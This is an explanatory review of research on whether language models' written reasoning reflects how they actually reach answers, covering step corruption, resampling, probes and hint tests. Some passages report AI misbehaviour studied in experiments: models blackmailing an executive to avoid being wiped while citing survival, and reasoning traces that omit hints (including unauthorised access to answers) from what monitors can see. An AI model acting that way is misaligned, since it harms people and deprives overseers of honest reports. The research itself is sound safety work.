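| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
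| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

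Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, and dots never improved it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither encoded wording nor extra computation explained why traces helped. This conclusion is reasonable for AQuA, where the trace added 15 points. On the other seven tasks, the trace added less than five points or lowered accuracy, so there was little benefit to explain. Dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. A model trained to use them might do better.

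To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used a measure that needs less computation: how often the answer is the same with and without written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They also tested addition, varying the difficulty by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models gave the same answer more often, and so did models of a given size on easier sums. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, and that people who need faithful explanations may sometimes have to choose a less capable model.

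### Is the score just accuracy?

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. The Llama 2 models showed the same decline in measured faithfulness as size increased. In the Pythia models, the decline began at about 1 billion parameters, so 13 billion isn't a general turning point.

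They also noticed that weak models often favour one letter, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so the match is not evidence of whether it uses the trace. To correct for this, they divided the share of matching answers by how often the model kept the same letter after they shuffled the options. Accuracy accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the corrected score ($R^2$ = 0.74), so they doubted that the score is a good measure of faithfulness.

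However, the correction probably creates part of that relationship. Before the correction, $R^2$ was only 0.025. A model that always answers A keeps its letter after every shuffle, so its score is 1 divided by 1, or 1. With four options, a model that always answers correctly keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, because the right option moves, so its score is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. The two scores differ because the models differ in accuracy, regardless of how either model uses its trace.

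The objection is still sound, and arithmetic supports it better than the correlation does. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96 per cent of the time both with and without a trace. Whenever its two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so they can differ on at most about 8 per cent of questions, and the model was bound to look unfaithful by this measure. On AQuA, where its accuracies were 28 and 43 per cent, there was no such limit. The ranking in the table follows unaided accuracy almost exactly; TruthfulQA is the only exception.

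So the 2023 result is better described as showing that larger models needed their traces less on these questions. The experiment didn't measure whether those traces described the computation less accurately.

Adding mistakes is less vulnerable to this objection because a false step can lead even a capable model towards a wrong answer. It produced higher scores than early answering on all eight tasks. But the model also wrote a new continuation each time, choosing its words partly at random, so its answer could have changed even without a mistake. This may explain some of the difference in scores.

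### Testing single steps

A score for a whole trace doesn't show which steps matter. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They deleted everything after it and measured how much of the right answer's lead over its strongest rival disappeared. If $m$ is that lead, in the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, their measure is

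$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

The score is 0 if corrupting the reasoning makes no difference and 100 if it eliminates the lead. On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 96.1 and Gemma 2 9B scored 61.5. On logic puzzles with invented words ("every wumpus is a zumpus"), Llama scored 20.6, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Gemma scored -52.5.

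A trace with no influence on the answer would score 0, but Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its answer doesn't depend on the trace. Corrupting these traces increased the lead by about half, so something in the edited text was affecting the answer. Some of the puzzles have the answer "False", and changing "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus" might make that answer look even more likely. A test in which the edit should lead to a specific new answer would have avoided this ambiguity.

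They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a trace, after which steps have little or even harmful influence. Their detailed results vary more than this range suggests. The influence peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, and at step 9 or 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task. On the logic puzzles, it peaked at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, which leaves no steps beyond the horizon. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a late corruption may have little effect either because the model doesn't use that step or because the correct steps before it were already enough.

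*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* removes one sentence of the trace at a time but leaves the later ones in place. Its necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Its sufficiency score is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees no other part of the trace. The combined score is necessity × (1 - sufficiency). If a trace has six sentences, two of which are necessary and one of which is sufficient, the combined score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28.

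The paper tested 16 models from 2025 and early 2026, though not all on every task. On school maths, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 87.5 per cent for necessity and 1.7 per cent for sufficiency, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 and 88.7 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's combined score was almost the same as o4-mini's. The paper describes low-scoring traces as decorative, and attributes the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (training that rewards successful answers). The evidence for that explanation is partly circular, because the paper used the behaviour of one low-scoring model, Grok 4, to classify it as lacking such training.

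These scores also don't justify the word "decorative". If someone removes "the hypotenuse is 13" but leaves "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", the model can still read off the answer. The sufficiency test shows the model the original question along with a single sentence from its trace. GPT-5.4 scored 98.2 per cent on film reviews, but it can presumably classify a short review without that sentence.

The paper also reports that Kimi K2.5's accuracy on school maths was 94 points higher with a trace than without, yet removing a step changed the answer only 1.4 per cent of the time. It concludes that the steps are interchangeable "scaffolding". But when the prompt asked for an immediate answer, the same model got only 0 to 3 per cent of film reviews right, where guessing would get about half. The paper reports tests with several prompt formats and attributes the low scores to Kimi being unable to answer without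 reasoning. Scores so far below chance are more likely to mean that the scoring program couldn't read the format of the model's replies, which makes the 94-point gain doubtful too.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that takes account of how steps support one another. For each step $A_i$, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps, $\sigma(A_i)$, that is enough to justify it. They then ask how much the remaining earlier steps, $R_i$, still help to predict it, given the question $q$:

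$$I(A_i; R_i \mid q, \sigma(A_i)).$$

A high value means that the model relies on text that doesn't support the step, for example if the sentence "let me break this down step by step" changed a later line about the length of a sprint. On maths and multi-step questions, more of this hidden dependence at the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty. This dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so accuracy can't replace a faithfulness test.

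### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

Forcing an early answer shows the answer a model would give if interrupted, but the model may have reached that answer much earlier than its text suggests. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. At each point in a reasoning trace, they compared the probe's prediction with a forced early answer and with the judgement of another language model given only the text so far.

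On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the reader could predict the answer. On one question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer a probability above 90 per cent from the beginning. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

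Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing out deliberation without indicating that it is already confident. They measure this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improve. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

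The researchers also tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU this saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy, so much of the later text was unnecessary for getting the answer right. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking, seem to reflect real uncertainty, because they were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. But written changes of mind did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

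Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each reasoning step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The two measures matched on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, ranging from 4 to 92 per cent across combinations of model and benchmark.

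In 58 per cent of the mismatches Li and colleagues recorded, the estimated probability barely moved during the step. They describe this as a model continuing to write after it has committed to an answer, but their definition can also include steps where the answer is already in the text and the estimate does not reflect it. Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text at steps that fell only into this category lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at such a step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random one, but these steps may come later on average, so the cut may have left more of the reasoning in place.

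### When the model needs the trace

These studies suggest that a trace matters more when the model can't answer without it. In the 2023 experiments, the two tasks with the lowest unaided accuracy had the highest scores. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between recall questions and difficult science questions. Smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also had a smaller gap between probe and reader on MMLU.

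Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Breaking the Chain*. Before making a decision, 12 models had to fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking checklist for a chemistry answer or a record of a program's variables as it runs. A fixed rule determines the decision from each structure, so every edit to the structure has exactly one correct result.

In the chemistry task, accuracy was low (about 27 per cent) with or without the checklist, and the mark is by definition a sum over the checklist's items. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's mark matched its checklist in 85 per cent of cases before an edit and 86 per cent after. Edits had less effect in the program task, because the code was still in the prompt and a capable model could work out the output directly. The largest Qwen3 model's output matched its own record 74 per cent of the time, but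 matched the edited record only 17 per cent of the time.

Somov and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which requires a match both before and after the edit. By that measure, the 32-billion-parameter model falls from 85 to 75 per cent on chemistry, even though it followed edited checklists as reliably as its own. The separate figures for before and after show the edit's effect more clearly.

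Difficulty alone isn't a good guide, though. On LogiQA, which had the second-highest score in 2023, the model's answer often depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning improved accuracy by only one point. When a model's confidence in its answer is low, any text, good or bad, may easily change that answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that stated steps influenced the answer less on harder problems for a smaller Qwen3 model, but not for a larger one.

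Li and colleagues found that activations and text disagreed most in the settings where traces improved accuracy most (a correlation of -0.42 between agreement and improvement). This result depended heavily on one planning benchmark, and the rank correlation wasn't statistically significant. It also doesn't contradict the other results, since a model can need the first half of its trace to find the answer and then keep writing. The evidence best supports the narrow claim that a model relies more on its trace when it has no other good route to the answer.

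### How an edit can mislead

**The model may repair the error.** The test then records that the model ignored the trace, as with the false hypotenuse of 14, which makes the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. Deletion has the same problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* notes that its estimates are biased if a model notices a missing step and fills it in.

Somov and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling models that someone might have edited the structure and that they should follow it anyway. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the strongest version of this instruction raised the strict score on chemistry from 52 to 63 per cent but lowered it on fact-checking from 31 to 21 per cent. When models could instead pass the structure to a program that applied the rule, the gap between the ordinary and strict scores fell below three points in most cases. Somov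 and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure came from difficulty with the calculation. That may be true for small models, but passing on an edited checklist is close to copying it, and a model can do that without accepting its contents.

Repair can't explain everything, because models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. (The corrections came from cases the models had originally got wrong, so those may have been harder.)

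**The text may be unlike anything the model would write.** Examples include rows of dots, mistakes written by another model, and a sudden demand for an answer mid-thought. The model might ignore such text, or the text might disrupt its answer, so the bias can go in either direction. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as one reason forced answers were less accurate than the probe in smaller models. Ye and colleagues discarded corruptions that were too improbable under the model, though their limit was much looser for logic and brackets than for arithmetic. Another remedy is to let the model write its own alternative from the chosen point.

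**The model answers from the edited transcript.** The edit makes the transcript conflict with the question, so an answer of 31 may not show how the model got 30 when the two agreed. Some models accept a transcript that contradicts itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* attached a wrong conclusion to each model's own reasoning and asked whether the model agreed. DeepSeek-R1 agreed 21.6 per cent of the time and Phi-4-reasoning 8.2 per cent. Models that depended more on individual steps also tended to agree more often, although with only 11 models this could be chance ($p = 0.09$). If the pattern is real, part of what looks like reliance on reasoning is a readiness to accept whatever the transcript contains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results also suggest this, since editing a step's text changed 88.2 per cent of answers, while replacing the activations behind it changed 76.9 per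 cent.

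## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen point

Many of the problems with editing a trace arise because the model didn't write the edited text. Researchers can avoid them by deleting a sentence and everything after it, then letting the model continue in its own words. One new continuation isn't enough, because language models usually generate each token by picking at random from the likely ones. The same question can therefore lead to different plans, mistakes and answers.

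A reasoning trace is one draw from a distribution of possible traces. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single draw is not enough to work out which sentences influenced the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. At one point the model wrote that the problem setup might contain an error, and later it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong. When the researchers regenerated the rest of the trace many times, the first sentence left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent, although the two sentences look equally important.

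To test a sentence this way, researchers keep the question and the trace before that sentence and generate, say, 100 continuations. They generate another 100 with the sentence included, then compare the final answers. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the variance of such an average as inversely proportional to the number of continuations, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. For an answer that appears about half the time, the share estimated from 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

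### Scoring the difference

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define two scores. Write $S_i$ for the sentence under test, $A$ for the answer when the trace includes it, and $A'$ for the answer when the model writes something else from that point. The first score is resampling importance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A') \,\|\, p(A)\,] = \sum_a p(A'=a)\,\ln\frac{p(A'=a)}{p(A=a)}.$$

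This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart.

The trouble is that a model often replaces a deleted sentence with the same thought in other words. Counterfactual importance therefore counts only the continuations whose first new sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from $S_i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\,].$$

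A small separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences can be compared by meaning. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, with 1 meaning the same direction. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement sentence as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in their dataset.

Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, and it writes "I'll use the Pythagorean theorem". After that sentence it usually answers 30, but sometimes it adds the legs to get a hypotenuse of 17 and answers 34.

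| Condition | Continuations | Answer 30 | Answer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Sentence deleted, model writes an equivalent one | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Sentence deleted, model writes something different | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Counterfactual importance uses the first and last rows:

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22.$$

Resampling importance combines the last two rows, where 68 per cent of the answers are 30, and comes to only 0.04 because the 60 equivalent sentences reduce the difference. Apart from sampling noise, mixing in continuations that behave like the original can only bring the two distributions closer together, so the measure underestimates sentences that the model tends to reproduce. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that it may overestimate them.

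Neither score indicates whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. If the sentence had lowered the share of 30s from 50 to 20 per cent, its counterfactual importance would also have been 0.22. Du and colleagues make this objection and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the divergence. They prefer a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage, which is the chance of reaching a given answer just after the sentence minus the chance just before it. In the example, the advantage for the answer 30 is 80 - 68 = 12 percentage points.

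### Which sentences changed the answer

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They tested it on 1,000 maths problems and chose ten that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

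Early answering gives a different ranking, with calculations producing the largest changes. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit usually corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 needs only three (110), so the answer is 19. The model was heading towards 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it began converting the number to decimal. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Early answering did not show this rise, because the model had only started the conversion and couldn't yet use the result.

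Interrupting the model for an answer shows what it can do with the text so far, while resampling also includes the effect of what that text leads it to write next. A plan can greatly affect the outcome before the model has used it to calculate any numbers.

Du and colleagues found that few reasoning steps mattered much. They split traces into steps at blank lines and called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2 per cent of steps qualified in a small Qwen3 model with its extended reasoning mode off, and a smaller share did with it on. In correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most often consequential. With extended reasoning on, so were calculations, which had scored low in *Thought Anchors*.

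They also asked other language models to read the trace and pick out the consequential steps. The best model did better than chance, but it scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Language models therefore seem to have difficulty with this task, as did the graduates who tried to guess which sentence influenced the next one.

### Ideas that come back

If you delete a sentence such as "the hypotenuse is 13", the model may write it again two lines later, and the comparison then suggests that the sentence made no difference. Leaving the later text in place doesn't solve this. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed or paraphrased one step at a time in otherwise intact traces and got highly correlated results from every kind of change. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover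 the answer from other steps.

Macar and colleagues use a measure called resilience. They delete a sentence, regenerate the trace from that point and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it is similar enough, they regenerate again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears.

A second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the idea has disappeared completely:

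$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A)\,].$$

The researchers applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the system that afternoon. For each of four models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model classified each outcome on a six-point scale from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

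Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance, which excludes cases where the removed idea returns, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences about planning the blackmail scored higher. Without that exclusion, counterfactual importance was roughly equal across all types of sentence.

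Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't consider it definitive evidence about whether the models have such a motive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so a motive that comes directly from the prompt would still be there. The experiment shows that writing the motive down makes little difference to these decisions, but the motive itself could still influence them.

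### Inserted sentences and the model's own

The same study compared resampling with the older practice of inserting text. Macar and colleagues call a replacement sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point. To find such sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model and selected those that expressed the intended idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Their off-policy sentences came from a person, other models, or the same model's traces in other contexts.

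In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences mostly had near-zero effects on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how the model responded in the text immediately around each insertion, giving the percentage of insertions it ignored and the percentage after which it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on with its plan.

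| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Same model, same context (on-policy) | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

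In the blackmail scenario, the local differences are smaller than the effects on the final decision. The model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed its plan only three to five percentage points more often in response to them. In maths, the model ignored on-policy sentences most and handwritten ones least, although the on-policy ones scored slightly higher on a separate scale of average effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

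The model has only the text to go on, so a sentence typed by a person would lead to the same distribution of continuations as an identical sentence written by the model. The on-policy sentences must therefore have differed from the handwritten ones in what they said or how well they fitted the context. In the paper's examples, a handwritten insertion reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy one, "However, that's speculative", responds to a guess the model has just made about who might have a passcode. The researchers matched sentences by general type, not exact content, so some of the on-policy sentences' greater effect may come from more specific objections. Using wording the model is likely to produce doesn't seem to be enough, because insertions composed by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than on-policy sentences.

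Text from elsewhere can have a large effect on a model's choice of action, though a whole argument seems to redirect the model more easily than a stray remark does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the opening of a reasoning trace from another, in 396 pairs where the two had led to different actions. The model gave the other trace's action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original prompt's action only 0.13 to 0.17, whether the opening made up about 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the other trace.

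A model can ignore an inserted sentence without recognising that it was inserted, since an irrelevant sentence may have little effect on what comes next. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detect changes to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and are about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cautions that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they noticed an edit, which makes such results harder to interpret.

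These results weaken some of the evidence from handmade edits. If a handwritten sentence doesn't change a decision, that is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter. This objection is weaker for edits to arithmetic, where models responded readily to handwritten text.

### Selecting on later events

Counterfactual++ importance has a statistical problem because it keeps or discards each continuation based on what the model writes later, and that later text may be related to the decision for reasons that don't involve the deleted sentence.

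Suppose that a sentence about survival has no effect, so 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail whether or not the trace includes it. Suppose also that models tend to mention survival again when justifying blackmail, doing so in 30 of those 60 continuations but in only 10 of the other 40. Discarding every continuation that mentions survival again leaves 30 with blackmail and 30 without. The blackmail rate appears to fall from 60 to 50 per cent, and the sentence scores 0.02 despite having no effect. That score is several times the figures reported for self-preservation.

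This bias tends to create differences, so it doesn't easily explain the near-zero scores for self-preservation, although it could in principle cancel a real effect. It is a more serious concern for planning, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to send a threatening email will rarely end with the model sending one. Keeping only those continuations is nearly the same as selecting the ones without blackmail, so part of the higher score for planning sentences may be an artefact.

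Simple resampling doesn't have this problem. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* shows that the estimate stays unbiased even if researchers choose the starting point after reading the whole original trace, because that trace is already fixed when the new continuations begin. To keep an idea out of the reasoning, researchers could resample each sentence that expresses it as soon as the sentence appears, so that every choice depends only on text the model has already written.

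*Thought Anchors* sets its threshold at the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. The embeddings used to measure similarity also reflect wording and topic. "The hypotenuse is 13" and "the hypotenuse is 14" would probably score as very similar, so the filter could discard the change that a flip-to-target test requires.

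### Certainty, noise and cost

Resampling can't measure much when a model always reaches the same answer. A capable model will answer 30 to the triangle problem from almost any starting point, so every sentence in its trace will score about zero, even though changing the written 13 to 14 might make it answer 31. Du and colleagues describe the same situation for a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. A step can be logically necessary and have no advantage because the model was certain to write it, or something equivalent, anyway. They don't regard this as a flaw, since advantage measures how much a step changes the expected outcome. But it means a low score isn't evidence that a step is idle or unfaithful.

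Researchers choose the problems for these experiments selectively. *Thought Anchors* used ten problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so its results may not apply to the many questions that a model nearly always gets right.

Near-certainty also makes counterfactual importance noisy, because few replacement sentences differ from the original. KL divergence can't be negative, so random variation pushes the average score up. With two possible answers and 100 continuations on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average. With only ten different replacements on one side, it would score about 0.055. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable at around that number of replacements. The scores of 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation are lower than chance alone would normally produce with 100 continuations. Either the researchers pooled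 more continuations for each estimate, or the decision was already close to certain at many of these sentences. If it was already close to certain, the low scores would be weaker evidence about the role of self-preservation.

The computation required limits what researchers can do about this. Twenty traces of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each sentence, require about 288,000 continuations. If each is as long as the rest of its original trace, they total roughly 600 million tokens. Doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens, because it doubles both the number of starting points and the length of each continuation. Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation the main limitation of the approach and think it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

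The researchers also tried a design that needs less compute, on a model deciding whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a CV, they generated 500 traces, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a refusal 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes for all eight CVs, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. Some smaller effects look like noise. For example, "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the chance by about 2.5 points for two CVs and raised it by 1.5 for another.

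*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids the variation between samples by keeping one response fixed. The researchers change the prompt and measure how the model's probability for each next token in that response changes. This method doesn't need many continuations, but it can't show what the model would have written if its reasoning had taken another direction.

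### Necessity and sufficiency in one number

Another approach combines resampling with deliberate errors to estimate whether a step is both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines the probability of necessity and sufficiency as the probability that an outcome would happen with its possible cause and would not happen without it. This is hard to measure because it depends on what would happen in the same case both with and without the cause. In the triangle example, the model gives the answer 30 in 80 per cent of continuations with the plan and in 50 per cent of those where a different sentence replaces it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how many of the cases that succeed without the plan would also succeed with it.

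*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gets a single number by assuming that the original trace always leads to the right answer. The probability is then

$$1 - P(\text{right answer} \mid do(\text{trace with a corrupted step})).$$

To measure how necessary a reasoning step is, researchers corrupt it, have a model write the rest several times, and subtract the share of continuations that reach the right answer from 1. If four out of ten succeed, the step scores 0.6. The method accepts a trace as sufficient after it gives the right answer once, even though another run from the same trace might give a wrong one. This may matter little when the model is given the complete trace, since the last lines usually state the answer. The method also requires new continuations to differ in meaning from the original steps. This can exaggerate a step's necessity, because it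 excludes continuations in which the model recovers by writing the same step again.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, applied this kind of estimate to traces for ten questions. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, regenerated everything after it and checked whether the final answer was still correct. The average score was 0.41. After they removed low-scoring steps, the remaining steps averaged 0.88, and the lowest score rose from 0.21 to 0.67. They concluded that the original traces contained many redundant steps, but noted that the sample was small.

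Removing low-scoring steps raises the average almost by definition, so the original 0.41 is more informative. It means that corrupting a step led to a wrong answer about four times in ten. In the other cases, the model may have corrected the error, reached the answer another way, or not used the step at all. Pruning can also make a step necessary that wasn't before. If a trace calculates the hypotenuse twice and someone deletes one calculation, the answer then depends on the other.

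## Planting a hint and following its effect

Editing or regenerating a trace tests only the sentences a model wrote, so neither method can find an influence that the model left out. The hint test addresses this limitation by adding an influence to the prompt, so researchers know in advance what the trace should mention.

### The procedure

Suppose the triangle question has four options: 30, 31, 32 and 34 cm. The test then has four steps:

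1. Ask the question and record the answer, say 30.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 32.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to 32.
4. Check whether the new trace mentions the professor.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the trace mentions the cue. The evidence that the cue mattered is the change in the model's answer, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

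A model that picks its tokens partly at random will sometimes switch answers regardless of the hint. Suppose it switches to the hinted option on 20 per cent of questions and to the other two new options on a combined 10 per cent. If chance switches spread evenly across the three options, they account for about 5 of the 20 points, so in a quarter of the kept cases the hint had no influence for the trace to include. The even-spread assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try. Pointing every hint at a wrong option avoids that problem.

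The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, they used a pattern as the cue instead of a remark, reordering the options so that the correct answer was always in the same position (B, for example). Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for them, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

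The hint test belongs to a wider family of tests that edit the input and check whether the explanation mentions the edit. These tests also work for explanations that a model writes after its answer. If adding "slow" to "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" changes the model's label to negative, the explanation should mention slowness. Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel and colleagues also considered how much an edit shifts the model's probabilities. The hint test ignores such shifts because its third step discards every case in which the cue changed the model's confidence but not its answer.

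### Results for reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which is the sort of thing a supervisor would most want to know. According to Anthropic, Claude mentioned that hint 41 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19 per cent. Traces that left out a hint also tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

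Both models mentioned hints less often on the graduate-level GPQA questions than on MMLU. The relative drop was 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Benton and colleagues limit their conclusion about catching dangerous behaviour to settings like theirs, where a model doesn't need written reasoning to do the task.

A replication on 11 newer models, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), supports that limit. The models silently followed simple hints well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required a computation only at about the baseline rate. A model can copy "32" without mentioning its source, but if it has to work through a formula to get the number, the work is likely to show up in the trace. The lower scores on GPQA are consistent with this, because a hint that names an option is just as easy to copy when the question is hard.

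How often a model followed hints was a poor guide to how often it omitted them from its stated reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for omission. GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but was only moderately likely to follow them.

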